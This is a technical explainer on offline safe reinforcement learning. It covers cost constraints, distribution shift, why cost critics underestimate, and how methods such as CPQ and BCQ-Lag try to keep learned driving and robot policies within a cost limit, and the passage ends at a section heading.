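# Constraint violations by offline safe reinforcement learning under distribution shift

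## What does it mean for a policy learned from logged data to be safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions, such as how to steer a car, from a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which measures harm or danger. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. In the offline version, the program learns only from a fixed record of what earlier drivers, operators or programs did, and it makes no real decisions until the learning has ended.

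Researchers use the word "safe" for several different requirements, and a policy can meet one of them while failing another.

### A driving log as an example

Suppose a delivery firm has records of 10,000 trips by its human drivers. Ten times a second, the car's computer wrote one line to the log. Each line holds:

- the **state**, meaning what the sensors showed at that moment (speed, position in the lane, distance to the vehicle ahead)
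- the **action**, meaning what the driver did with the wheel and pedals
- the **reward**, here the metres of progress towards the destination
- the **cost**, here 1 point if the car came within a metre of another vehicle, 50 points if it hit one, and otherwise 0.

An **episode** (or trajectory) is one complete trip. A **policy** is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each possible action. The drivers had unwritten policies of their own, and the mixture of these that produced the log is the **behaviour policy**. Some of the 10,000 trips include collisions. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) starts from a similar log, with some high-speed collisions in it, and looks for a way to derive an effective policy that still respects a safety limit.

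The cost needs its own column because reward alone can favour dangerous driving. A car rewarded for speed may score well by driving fast, as Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but fast driving raises the chance of a collision. One could subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, but the right weight is hard to find, and a poor one makes the policy too risky or too cautious. Setting a limit on the cost instead lets the designer specify the acceptable level directly.

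### The objective

The usual mathematical form is the **constrained Markov decision process (CMDP)**. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the field's standard benchmark, DSRL, build it from six parts: the possible states, the possible actions, a transition function, a reward function, a cost function and a distribution of starting states. The transition function gives the probability of each next state once the current state and action are known. "Markov" means that earlier history adds nothing to that prediction. A cost limit κ completes the problem:

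$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximize } R_\pi \text{ while keeping } C_\pi \le \kappa$$

Here π is the policy, and R_π and C_π are the expected total reward and expected total cost of an episode in which the car follows π, where "expected" means averaged over very many episodes. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among all policies whose average cost per episode is at most κ.

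The same formula applies to online and offline learning. An online learner can estimate both averages by driving with the policy and recording the results. An offline learner does not know the transition function and cannot draw new episodes from it, so it has to use logged data to estimate the average cost of a policy that nobody has driven.

Papers also differ in how they add up the cost. Liu and colleagues count every step of a finite episode in full. Xu and colleagues multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later costs count for less. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 500 (fifty seconds into a trip) counts for less than 1 per cent of its full weight. Experiments often use both conventions. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, note that the implementations they tested train their value estimates on discounted sums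 but are evaluated on undiscounted totals, so the quantity a method controls in training is only a proxy for the reported cost.

### Soft and hard constraints

The limit in the formula applies to an average, so it is a **soft constraint**. Xu and colleagues define a **hard constraint** as one that allows no violation at any time step of the trajectory, but their own method addresses soft constraints. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) write that every earlier offline method they knew of did the same. They object that a soft constraint with a positive limit always leaves some chance of a violation.

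A limit on the average penalty allows individual trips to exceed it by a wide margin. Suppose a driving policy may average at most 10 penalty points per trip. On nine of ten trips it receives 2 points, for two moments too close to another vehicle. On the tenth it receives 70, for one collision and twenty such moments. The average is 8.8, so the policy counts as safe, although one trip in ten reaches seven times the limit. A policy that receives 11 points on every trip, for eleven close passes, would fail the same test, even though it never collides and most people would rather ride in its car.

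Tetteh and Fleming looked for this pattern in trained policies by averaging the cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes. They tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. On one task, in which a simulated robot must reach goals among hazards, policies trained with the CPO algorithm had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, but their worst 10 per cent of episodes averaged 139. These policies learned online, by trial and error, so the result does not measure offline methods. It is also a single case, since the mean cost in the other eight combinations of algorithm and task already exceeded the limit, so the average alone showed the problem.

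Other requirements fall between these. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations. The table shows how four of them apply to the ten trips above, if those trips are typical of the policy.

| Requirement | With the example's numbers | Do the ten trips meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Trips cost at most 10 on average | Yes, the average is 8.8 |
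| Joint chance constraint | At most 5% of trips include a collision | No, 10% do |
| Total cost, with certainty | Every trip costs at most 10 | No, one costs 70 |
| Cost at each step, with certainty | No step of any trip has a cost | No, every trip has some |

A soft constraint can still protect individual episodes if the limit is low enough. Wachi and colleagues cite an inequality under which the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. If a policy averages 0.05 unsafe steps per trip, at most 5 per cent of its trips contain one. If it averages 10, the bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

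The right requirement depends on the harm. For brake wear or fuel use, limiting the average seems adequate. Zhao and colleagues argue that many important real-world constraints must instead hold every time, and give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may release it only over a stable surface. If the robot breaks the glass once, releasing it safely on other occasions does not undo the damage.

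A hard constraint in a CMDP can simply require the expected total cost to equal zero, as *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Because no step can have a negative cost, good episodes can't offset bad ones, so an expected cost of zero rules out violations. Zheng and colleagues note that approximation errors make it hard for a learned cost estimate to equal exactly zero, so a literal test would reject nearly every policy. There are also states from which no policy can avoid a violation, such as a car at motorway speed five metres behind a stationary lorry, and a hard constraint has to come with some account of what the policy should do there.

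### Normalized cost, normalized reward and degenerate safety

Costs and rewards have different scales in different tasks, so papers rescale both. **Normalized cost** is the average episode cost divided by the cost limit:

$$C_{\text{normalized}} = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}$$

A value above 1 counts as a violation. The ten trips score 0.88. If the limit is zero, Liu and colleagues add a small positive number to the numerator and denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The score depends on the limit as much as on the driving, so the same trips would score 1.76 under a limit of 5. The score is also an average, so it does not show the collision.

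**Normalized reward** places the policy's reward between the lowest and highest totals on record for the task:

$$R_{\text{normalized}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

A score of 1 matches the best recorded episode and 0 matches the worst. A new policy can score above 1 or below 0 by doing better or worse than every recorded episode.

Normalized cost should be read together with normalized reward, because a policy can keep its cost low by doing almost nothing. A delivery car that never leaves the depot has no collisions and a normalized cost of 0. Low cost from a policy that achieves almost nothing is **degenerate safety**, indicated by a normalized reward near or below zero. Zheng and colleagues report clear cases for constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the method of Xu and colleagues. On a task in which a simulated four-legged robot should run, CPQ has a normalized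 cost of 0.00 and a normalized reward of 0.00. On another, in which a similar robot should move forward within a speed limit, the cost is again 0.00 but the reward is −1.01. That reward is below the worst recorded episode's by slightly more than the gap between the worst and best episodes. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a driving simulator, where CPQ averaged a cost of 0.06 and a reward of −0.06.

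More than one method produces policies that avoid violations but earn little or no reward. FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a safer alternative, has a cost of 0.00 and a reward of −0.04 on a swimming task. Anyone who counts only violations would record such policies as successes.

### Why train from a log at all

An online learner finds out that a manoeuvre is dangerous by trying it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk of violations during this exploration as inherent. That risk is unacceptable on public roads and in medicine. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) notes that treating patients with a half-trained policy would be out of the question. Offline training removes this risk because the learner uses a log of past events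 and causes no new collisions, so only the finished policy has to be safe.

Learning only from logged data also prevents the learner from correcting its estimates by trying actions. Suppose no driver in the log ever overtook on a particular bend, and the learned cost estimate for doing so is far too low. An online learner would try it, incur the cost and revise the estimate. Xu and colleagues stress that an offline learner cannot do this, so the error remains and may lead the policy to favour the manoeuvre.

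The collisions in the log are therefore valuable because they are the only direct evidence of the cost assigned to a collision and of what leads up to one. A firm with very careful drivers might have no collisions in its log. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case, where the log contains no unsafe samples and the learner has to rely on a separate description of the constraint.

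In experiments, researchers can often choose a method's settings by running the trained policies in a simulator, which a firm with only logged data cannot do. Liu and colleagues tuned the methods in their benchmark this way, with the stated aim of showing each at its best. They acknowledge that tuning without a simulator remains an open research problem.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

**Distribution shift** is any difference between the logged data and the conditions in which the policy is used. It covers four situations that require different tests.

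**New actions.** The learned policy does things that the drivers did not do, even when the roads, car, traffic and limit are the same. Levine and colleagues explain that this is part of the purpose of offline learning, because a policy can improve on the log only by acting differently from it. Learning such a policy therefore involves answering "what if" questions. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) gives the example of using data from expert drivers to work out what would happen if a beginner took the wheel.

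Training a policy to copy the log would avoid the problem, but it is a poor solution. A policy that copies all the drivers reproduces their collisions. Xu and colleagues argue that copying only the safe trips discards high-reward stretches of driving from the other trips, which a better policy could have combined with safe ones.

**Unfamiliar states.** A car that brakes later than any driver in the log will end up closer to the vehicle ahead, at a higher speed, than the log ever shows. The policy then has little or no data about what to do next. This too can happen when the environment hasn't changed, either because of the new actions or because a rare situation comes up that the log missed. *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the shift in actions as a problem during training, as the learned policy moves away from the behaviour policy,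 and the shift in states as a problem at deployment. Levine and colleagues note that a bound on how far the policy departs from the behaviour policy also bounds the shift in states.

The cost limit can change after training. If the firm lowers it from 10 points per trip to 5, the roads and the log stay the same, but the policy was trained to meet the old limit. Of the methods that Liu and colleagues tested, only the Constrained Decision Transformer can adapt to a new limit without being retrained from scratch.

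**The environment can change** after the data is logged. For example, the roads may freeze in winter, or the firm may load its cars more heavily. The transition function is then different, so the same pedal pressure in the same state leads to a different next state. More data from the old conditions would not help much, because outcomes have changed even in situations that the log covers densely.

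Published results cover these four very unevenly. The DSRL benchmark runs each policy in the simulator that produced its log, so its scores reflect new actions and any unfamiliar states they lead to. Liu and colleagues also provide filters that remove parts of the data, so researchers can test a policy on cost limits and situations missing from its log. They discuss environmental change only as a direction for future work. For the delivery car, a normalized cost below 1 on this kind of benchmark would be evidence that it stays within its cost limit on the roads where its drivers kept the log, in the same conditions, but the frozen road would remain untested.

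## Why can a policy meet its cost limit in training and exceed it in use?

An offline learner adjusts its policy until the estimated cost is within the limit, but that estimate comes from logged driving. The finished policy may reach situations that the logged drivers rarely met, where the estimate may be far too low.

### How a cost critic learns from a log

Many methods estimate cost with a **cost critic**, a learned function Q(s, a) that predicts the total future cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on. The log does not contain this number, because the drivers went on to follow their own policies and not π. Training relies instead on the **Bellman equation**, which splits the future cost into the cost of the present step and the discounted cost of everything after it:

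$$Q^\pi(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that π takes there, and the symbol E stands for the average over both.

The log supplies the state s, the action a, the cost and the next state s′. The learner draws the next action a′ from the new policy, adds the logged cost to the critic's discounted prediction for s′ and a′, and moves Q(s, a) towards that target. If the step costs 1 and the critic predicts a further 3 from the next state, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Repeated passes carry the cost of a collision back to the states that led to it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes this procedure as a sequence of regression problems, known as fitted-Q evaluation, and treats it as the prototype of many practical methods.

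The regression minimizes the average squared difference between Q(s, a) and its target over the lines of the log. A state-action pair that never appears in the log adds nothing to this average, so the critic's prediction for it can be wrong by any amount. Such predictions still affect training because the new policy chooses a′. If π overtakes on the bend where no driver did, and the predicted cost of doing so is 10 too low, the target for the previous step is 9.9 too low.

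### From error on the log to error under the policy

The **Bellman error** measures how far a critic is from satisfying the equation at one state and action:

$$\delta(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right] - Q(s,a)$$

A positive value means that the prediction is too low, given the step's cost and the critic's own predictions for what follows.

Let C_π be the true expected cost of an episode under π, this time with discounting, and let Ĉ_π be the critic's prediction of it at the start. To compare them, follow π through an episode and add up the Bellman errors, multiplying the error at step t by γ^t. Every prediction after the first appears twice in this sum, once with a plus sign as the future of one step and once with a minus sign as the present of the next, and the two cancel. The step costs and the first prediction remain:

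$$C_\pi - \hat{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\delta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The equation is exact, and its right-hand side depends only on errors at the states and actions that π visits. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of π's visits that fall on s and a, with later visits discounted, and let d_D(s, a) be the corresponding share of the log. The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ), so:

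$$C_\pi - \hat{C}_\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\delta(s,a)$$

Training controls a different average, in which d_D supplies the weights. To get from one to the other, write d_π as d_D multiplied by the ratio d_π/d_D, and let M be the largest value of that ratio. Then:

$$\left|C_\pi - \hat{C}_\pi\right| \le \frac{M}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_D(s,a)\,\left|\delta(s,a)\right|$$

M is the **coverage coefficient**, which most theoretical papers call the concentrability coefficient. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) define it as this maximum ratio in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, and explain that a large value makes it hard to learn about the policy from the data. If π visits something that the log does not contain, M is infinite and the inequality puts no limit on the error.

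The derivation also assumes that the environment has not changed. If the road has since frozen, the estimate can be wrong even when the policy goes exactly where the drivers went.

### The corridor

A hospital's delivery robot makes one choice per trip, between the main hall and a narrow service corridor. Either route incurs a cost of 1 point for minor close passes. On one corridor trip in five, someone pushes a trolley out of a side door and the robot hits it, which adds 50 points. The average cost of a corridor trip is therefore 11, above the limit of 5.

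Only five of the 250 logged trips used the corridor. The chance that all five passed without a collision is about one in three (0.8 to the fifth power). If that happened, a critic that fits the log perfectly predicts a cost of 1 for both routes. The corridor is shorter, so it earns more reward, and the new policy takes it on 60 per cent of trips.

| Route | Share of logged trips | Share of new policy's trips | Estimated cost | True cost |
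|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hall | 98% | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor | 2% | 60% | 1 | 11 |
| Average over the log's mix of routes | | | 1 | 1.2 |
| Average over the new policy's mix | | | 1 | 7 |

The critic underestimates the corridor's cost by 10. At the log's frequencies the average error is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which looks negligible. Under the policy it is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the estimated cost of 1 is in fact 7, well above the limit. The coverage coefficient is 0.6/0.02 = 30, and 30 × 0.2 gives the 6. (With one decision per trip, the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out.)

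The bound is exact here because all of the critic's error is where the ratio is largest. If the critic had been wrong about the main hall instead, the policy would have reduced the average error by going there less often. M therefore describes the worst case, so a high value does not prove that a policy will break its limit.

*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) uses a less pessimistic measure, which replaces the largest ratio with the root-mean-square ratio over the log. For the robot, the root-mean-square ratio is 4.26 and the root-mean-square error is 1.41. Their product is 6.03, so the milder measure gives almost the same warning. The paper also cites a proof that good coverage is not enough, even when the critic's family of functions contains the correct answer, so further assumptions about those functions are necessary.

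How well the logged data covers the possible states and actions can matter more than the quality of the logged behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* tested this in a small grid world without safety costs.

In that 2020 paper, DQN, a standard algorithm for online learning, failed when trained on a log from an expert policy but performed well when trained on a log of random behaviour, which covered far more states and actions.

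### Long episodes

A car makes thousands of decisions per trip, unlike the robot, which made one. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so underestimating the cost by an average of 0.05 per step under the policy adds up to 5 points, which would use up the robot's whole limit.

Longer episodes also give the policy more chances to leave the logged states. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of taking the car outside them, the car will leave them at least once in 63 per cent of 100-step episodes.

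Importance sampling could avoid the critic by reweighting whole logged episodes. An episode that π would produce twice as often as the drivers did counts double. The estimate is right on average if the drivers sometimes took every action that π takes. But the weights multiply from step to step, and Jiang and Xie show that the bound on them grows exponentially with episode length. If π is up to twice as likely as the drivers to take each logged action, the weight on one 20-step episode can exceed a million, and a few episodes then dominate the estimate.

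A critic avoids this exponential growth because the log only has to cover individual states and actions, not whole episodes. The amount of data needed still depends on length, though. In the guarantee Hong and colleagues prove for their algorithm, it grows with the square of their coverage measure and the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the fourth-power term by 10,000.

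### Why caution about reward does not ensure low cost

Offline methods without a safety limit face the same problem with reward, and they usually address it with pessimism, lowering the reward estimates of unfamiliar actions so that the policy has less reason to choose them. This may reduce cost as a side effect, if the lower estimate keeps the robot out of the corridor. But it doesn't discourage actions that are both familiar and dangerous. If many drivers in the log followed the vehicle ahead too closely and arrived early, the reward estimate for doing so is accurate and high, and pessimism doesn't lower it.

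A common form of pessimism trains two reward critics and uses the lower prediction. Doing the same for cost makes violations more likely, because the lower of two cost predictions tends to be an underestimate, and a cautious estimate of cost should be high. Xu and colleagues therefore use this method only for reward.

Researchers have built this asymmetry into their methods in several ways:

- Hong and colleagues add a term to each critic's training objective that compares its predictions for the policy's actions with those for the logged actions. The term has opposite signs in the two critics, so it pushes reward predictions for the policy's actions down and cost predictions up.
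- *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) makes the same two corrections for unsafe and out-of-distribution samples.
- Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the cost estimate with an asymmetric loss that discourages underestimates.
- Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, train several cost critics and use their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.

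To see how the last of these works, suppose five critics predict costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 for an action. The mean is 4, which is within a limit of 5. The standard deviation is 2.1, so the mean plus two standard deviations is 8.2, which exceeds the limit, and the action fails. Disagreement between critics is only a partial guide to error, because five critics trained on the same five collision-free corridor trips could all wrongly predict a cost of 1.

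### How optimization and a limit magnify small errors

A critic whose errors average zero can still produce a policy whose cost is too high. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 6, and the critic is equally likely to predict 4 or 8 for each, so its predictions are right on average. A learner that picks the action with the lowest predicted cost will almost certainly choose one with a prediction of 4, which appears to meet a limit of 5 even though the action's true cost is 6.

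Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) make this argument in general form in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and add that the low predictions then become targets for earlier states, so the bias can accumulate. They tested it on SAC-Lag, an algorithm that reuses old data but also keeps collecting new data. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On the two tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy complied poorly with the limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated cost as a key factor in violations during online training. The learners in both papers can still gather corrective data, but Guo and colleagues make the same argument for the offline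 setting.

Errors in cost estimates also matter more than errors in reward estimates. If a critic underestimates the reward of every action by 3, the best action is still the best. Wu and colleagues point out that cost estimates must be accurate in absolute terms, because the learner compares them with a fixed limit. If the limit is 5, an underestimate of 3 makes the learner accept a policy whose true cost is 7, and an overestimate of 3 makes it reject one whose true cost is 4. Raising cost estimates can therefore prevent violations but cause degenerate safety, where the learner rejects every useful policy and is left with ones that do almost nothing.

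### Why a Lagrange multiplier cannot repair the estimate

A common way to enforce the limit is a **Lagrange multiplier**, written λ, which acts as an adjustable price on cost. The learner chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\hat{R}_\pi - \lambda\,(\hat{C}_\pi - \kappa)$$

where the hats mark estimates and κ is the cost limit. After each change of policy, it also updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C}_\pi - \kappa)\right)$$

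The Lagrange multiplier rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The small positive number η sets how fast the multiplier changes.

An online learner can update the penalty weight using the measured cost of recent episodes. The hospital robot would record an average cost of 7 against a limit of 5, so the weight would rise. An offline learner uses the critic's estimate of 1 instead, so the weight falls to zero. The policy then maximizes reward alone and takes the corridor on every trip. Its true cost rises to 11, while the estimate stays at 1.

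Setting the multiplier high by hand would not help either. The critic predicts a cost of 1 for both routes, so any multiplier lowers their scores by the same amount and the corridor still scores higher. The multiplier can only trade reward against cost differences that the critic predicts.

Updating the penalty weight also requires broader data coverage than the final policy alone does. Training passes through many intermediate policies, and each update raises or lowers the weight depending on whether the current policy's cost is above or below the limit. Hong and colleagues say this is why their guarantee assumes that the log covers every candidate policy. Ko and colleagues warn that the updates become unreliable without that coverage. Their own algorithm avoids evaluating each intermediate policy and needs coverage only of an optimal one, although it still relies on assumptions about the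 functions it learns.

### BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag

The simplest offline safe methods combine a Lagrange multiplier with an existing offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the data. BCQ trains a model to generate actions like those in the log and allows only small changes to them. BEAR penalizes the policy based on a statistical distance between its actions and the logged ones. Adding a cost critic and the multiplier to either algorithm gives **BCQ-Lag** or **BEAR-Lag**, which are baselines in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and in the benchmark of Liu and colleagues.

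In both works, a PID controller adjusts the multiplier in response to the current excess over the limit, the accumulated past excess and the rate of change. This can make the multiplier steadier, but the excess is still the critic's estimate.

Staying close to the log does address the coverage problem, since it keeps the ratio of visits down. The difficulty is that a log may itself contain a lot of unsafe behaviour. Xu and colleagues write the combined approach as a search for the highest estimated reward under two constraints:

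1. The average predicted cost must be within the limit.
2. The policy's distance from the behaviour policy must be below a small threshold.

There may be no policy that satisfies both the cost limit and the constraint that keeps the policy close to the logged data. Suppose half the trips in a log come from careful drivers, who average 2 penalty points a trip, and half from reckless ones, who average 20. A policy that reproduces this mixture averages 11. To meet a limit of 5, it must behave like the reckless drivers on no more than one trip in six. If the second constraint lets it reduce their share only from a half to a third, its average cost cannot fall below 8. Loosening that constraint would permit the safer mixture, but it would also allow actions that no driver took.

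This conflict depends on how a method measures closeness to the logged data. If a method only required the policy to use logged actions, in any proportion, the policy could copy the careful drivers all the time. The argument therefore applies most strongly to methods that try to match how often each action occurs in the data.

The first constraint, as Xu and colleagues write it, has another weakness. It averages the predicted cost over the states in the log, so a state that makes up 2 per cent of the log has a weight of 2 per cent, however often the new policy would visit it. A policy can therefore satisfy this constraint and still exceed the cost limit in use, even when the critic's predictions are accurate.

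Xu and colleagues tested both baselines on three simulated walking and running robots, where the cost was the torque applied to the joints. Half of each log came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. In BEAR-Lag, the multipliers for cost and closeness rose alternately until the two penalties weakened the effect of reward. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves zigzagged for a similar reason. Xu and colleagues developed a competing method and tested only three tasks, but the results fit the conflict they describe.

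Even where a policy can stay close to the log, doing so guarantees little about its cost. Guo and colleagues prove that such a policy's cost is at most the behaviour policy's cost plus a term that depends on the distance between the two policies. If the behaviour policy exceeds the limit, so does the bound. The extra term also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. With a maximum cost of 1 per step and a divergence of 0.01 in every state, the term is about 1,400 even with its smaller component set to zero. No policy can have a discounted cost above 100 under those conditions, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible cost.

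Xu and colleagues concluded that a method should not force the policy to match the mixture of behaviour in the logged data. Their method, constraints-penalized Q-learning, instead raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions.

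## How do constraints-penalized Q-learning and COptiDICE try to keep costs under a limit?

Constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ; Xu and colleagues) raises cost estimates for individual actions. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) instead raises the estimated cost of the whole policy. The two groups worked at about the same time, and neither paper tests the other's method.

### CPQ, step 1: raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

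CPQ trains a cost critic, written Q_c, and a reward critic, written Q_r. An ordinary cost critic minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and the Bellman target. CPQ subtracts a second term:

$$\min_{Q_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[\left(Q_c(s,a)-y_c\right)^2\right]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right]$$

Here D is the log, y_c is the Bellman target, ν is a distribution over out-of-distribution (OOD) actions and α is a positive weight. Because of the minus sign, the learner can reduce the expression by raising Q_c for the actions that ν generates. The first term keeps the estimate close to its target for actions that are common in the log, but only the second term directly affects the estimate for an action that never appears there.

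To find unfamiliar actions, CPQ first trains a **conditional variational autoencoder**, a pair of neural networks, on the log. The encoder turns an action and its state into a probability distribution over a short numerical code, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the code. Training favours accurate reconstruction and penalizes code distributions that differ from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so logged actions tend to have code distributions close to that curve. During the main training, CPQ samples several actions from the current policy at each logged state. The actions whose code distributions diverge from the bell curve by at least a threshold d make up ν. If there are none, the second term disappears and the cost critic trains as usual.

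The weight α increases automatically, only while the average estimate for flagged actions is below 1.5 times the cost limit.

A simpler design would raise the estimated cost of every action that the new policy proposes. Xu and colleagues reject it because many of those actions are familiar, and the log already contains enough data to estimate their costs. Their design depends on the autoencoder to distinguish familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. But the autoencoder trains only on logged actions, so its objective doesn't force an unfamiliar action to have a distant code. If an unfamiliar action isn't flagged, it keeps whatever cost the critic predicts.

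### Steps 2 and 3: filtering the reward

One neural network produces all the cost predictions, so raising some of them also changes the predictions for similar actions that the log does contain. In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues found that a Lagrange multiplier did not work well with a cost critic distorted in this way. CPQ therefore uses the critic only to check whether an action's estimated cost is within the limit κ. In step 2, this check enters the target for the reward critic:

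$$y_r = r+\gamma\,\mathbf{1}\left[Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa\right]Q_r(s',a')$$

The indicator **1**[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An action that fails the check therefore adds nothing to the estimated future reward. Step 3 improves the policy under the same filter:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\mathbf{1}\left[Q_c(s,a)\le\kappa\right]Q_r(s,a)\right]$$

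Suppose the delivery car has a cost limit of 5, and one log entry shows it slowing down behind a lorry, with a reward of 2 and no cost. In the next state, the current policy gives equal probability to three actions. The threshold d is 2, and no driver in the log overtook on this bend.

| Action in the next state | Divergence of its code | Estimated cost before step 1 | Estimated cost after step 1 | Estimated reward | Reward after the filter |
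|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the distance | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Follow closely | 0.4 | 6 | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| Overtake on the bend | 4.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 70 | 0 |

Without CPQ's changes, the reward target would be 2 + 0.99 × (40 + 50 + 70)/3 = 54.8, and the policy would move towards overtaking, which has the highest estimated reward and a low estimated cost. Step 1 flags overtaking and, over many updates, raises its cost estimate to about 7.5. Following closely also fails the cost check, because the logged data already gives it a high cost estimate. Only keeping its distance passes, so the filtered target is 2 + 0.99 × 40/3 = 15.2. Step 3 then shifts the policy towards keeping its distance, and the target rises to 2 + 0.99 × 40 = 41.6 once the policy always does so.

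The filter works as intended only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. Suppose the firm instead gave the car a negative reward for every second of travel, so that the best acceptable action had an estimated reward of −40. A rejected action would score 0, so the policy would choose it over the acceptable one.

Another problem arises when every action in a state fails the check. If the car is already too close to the lorry, every action may have an estimated cost above 5. All of them then score 0, so step 3 does not make the policy more likely to choose the least harmful one.

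The filter is also stricter than the soft constraint it is meant to enforce. In the hospital robot example, the corridor has a true cost of 11 per trip, the main hall has a cost of 1, and the limit is 5. A policy that took the corridor on 40 per cent of trips would average exactly 5 and comply. A CPQ learner with perfect estimates would still reject the corridor, because 11 is more than 5, and would use the hall every time. This leaves a margin for error but gives up some reward.

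### What the two theorems cover

Theorem 1 concerns step 1. It assumes that the critic stores a separate value for each state and action, as in a table, and that every flagged action occurs at least occasionally in the log. Under those conditions, a large enough α raises the estimated cost of every flagged action, in every logged state, to at least the limit. Written out as a sum, the new estimate is:

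$$\hat{Q}_c(s,a)=Q_c(s,a)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\frac{\nu(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}\right]$$

The sum starts from state s and action a and then follows π, and π_β is the behaviour policy. If an action makes up 1 per cent of the logged actions in some state but is the only one that ν generates there, its ratio is 100. An α of 0.08 then adds at least 4 to its estimated cost, enough to lift an estimate of 1 to a limit of 5. (The published proof wrongly treats a matrix with some negative entries as having none. The conclusion still holds, because no term of the sum is negative and the first is already large enough.)

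The theorem's condition on flagged actions excludes actions that never appear in the data, which are the case that motivated the method. If no driver ever overtook on the bend, π_β is zero for that action and the ratio is undefined. The estimate would probably still rise, because no logged example would lower it, but the theorem does not prove this.

Xu and colleagues intend to leave the estimates for familiar actions unchanged, but the later terms of the sum raise the estimated cost of a familiar action if the policy tends to take flagged actions afterwards.

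Theorem 2 shows that, after enough training, the policy's *estimated* cost is within the limit in every logged state. It also puts an upper bound on the gap between the policy's estimated reward and that of the best safe policy obtainable from the log, provided that the critics' squared Bellman errors stay below some number δ.

The first part is weaker than the paper's summary, which says that the safety constraint will be satisfied. The true cost can still exceed the limit if the estimate is too low, and CPQ corrects only the estimates of actions that it flags. In the robot's log, all five corridor trips passed without a collision. The robot avoids the corridor if the autoencoder flags it, but if the autoencoder accepts those five trips as familiar, the estimate of 1 passes the check and the robot takes the corridor every time, at a true cost of 11. The guarantee also requires at least one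 action in each state to pass the check.

The bound in the second part is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is at least 398,000√δ. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is uninformative unless δ is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The bound also grows as the log contains fewer examples of the rarest state the new policy visits, and it is infinite if that state is missing.

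Both theorems apply only to states in the log. Xu and colleagues write that they "do not care about out-of-distribution states", because training draws all its states from the log. That reasoning holds for training, but once the policy is deployed, the car's own driving determines which states it reaches, and the policy has no guarantee in states outside the log.

### CPQ on three simulated robots

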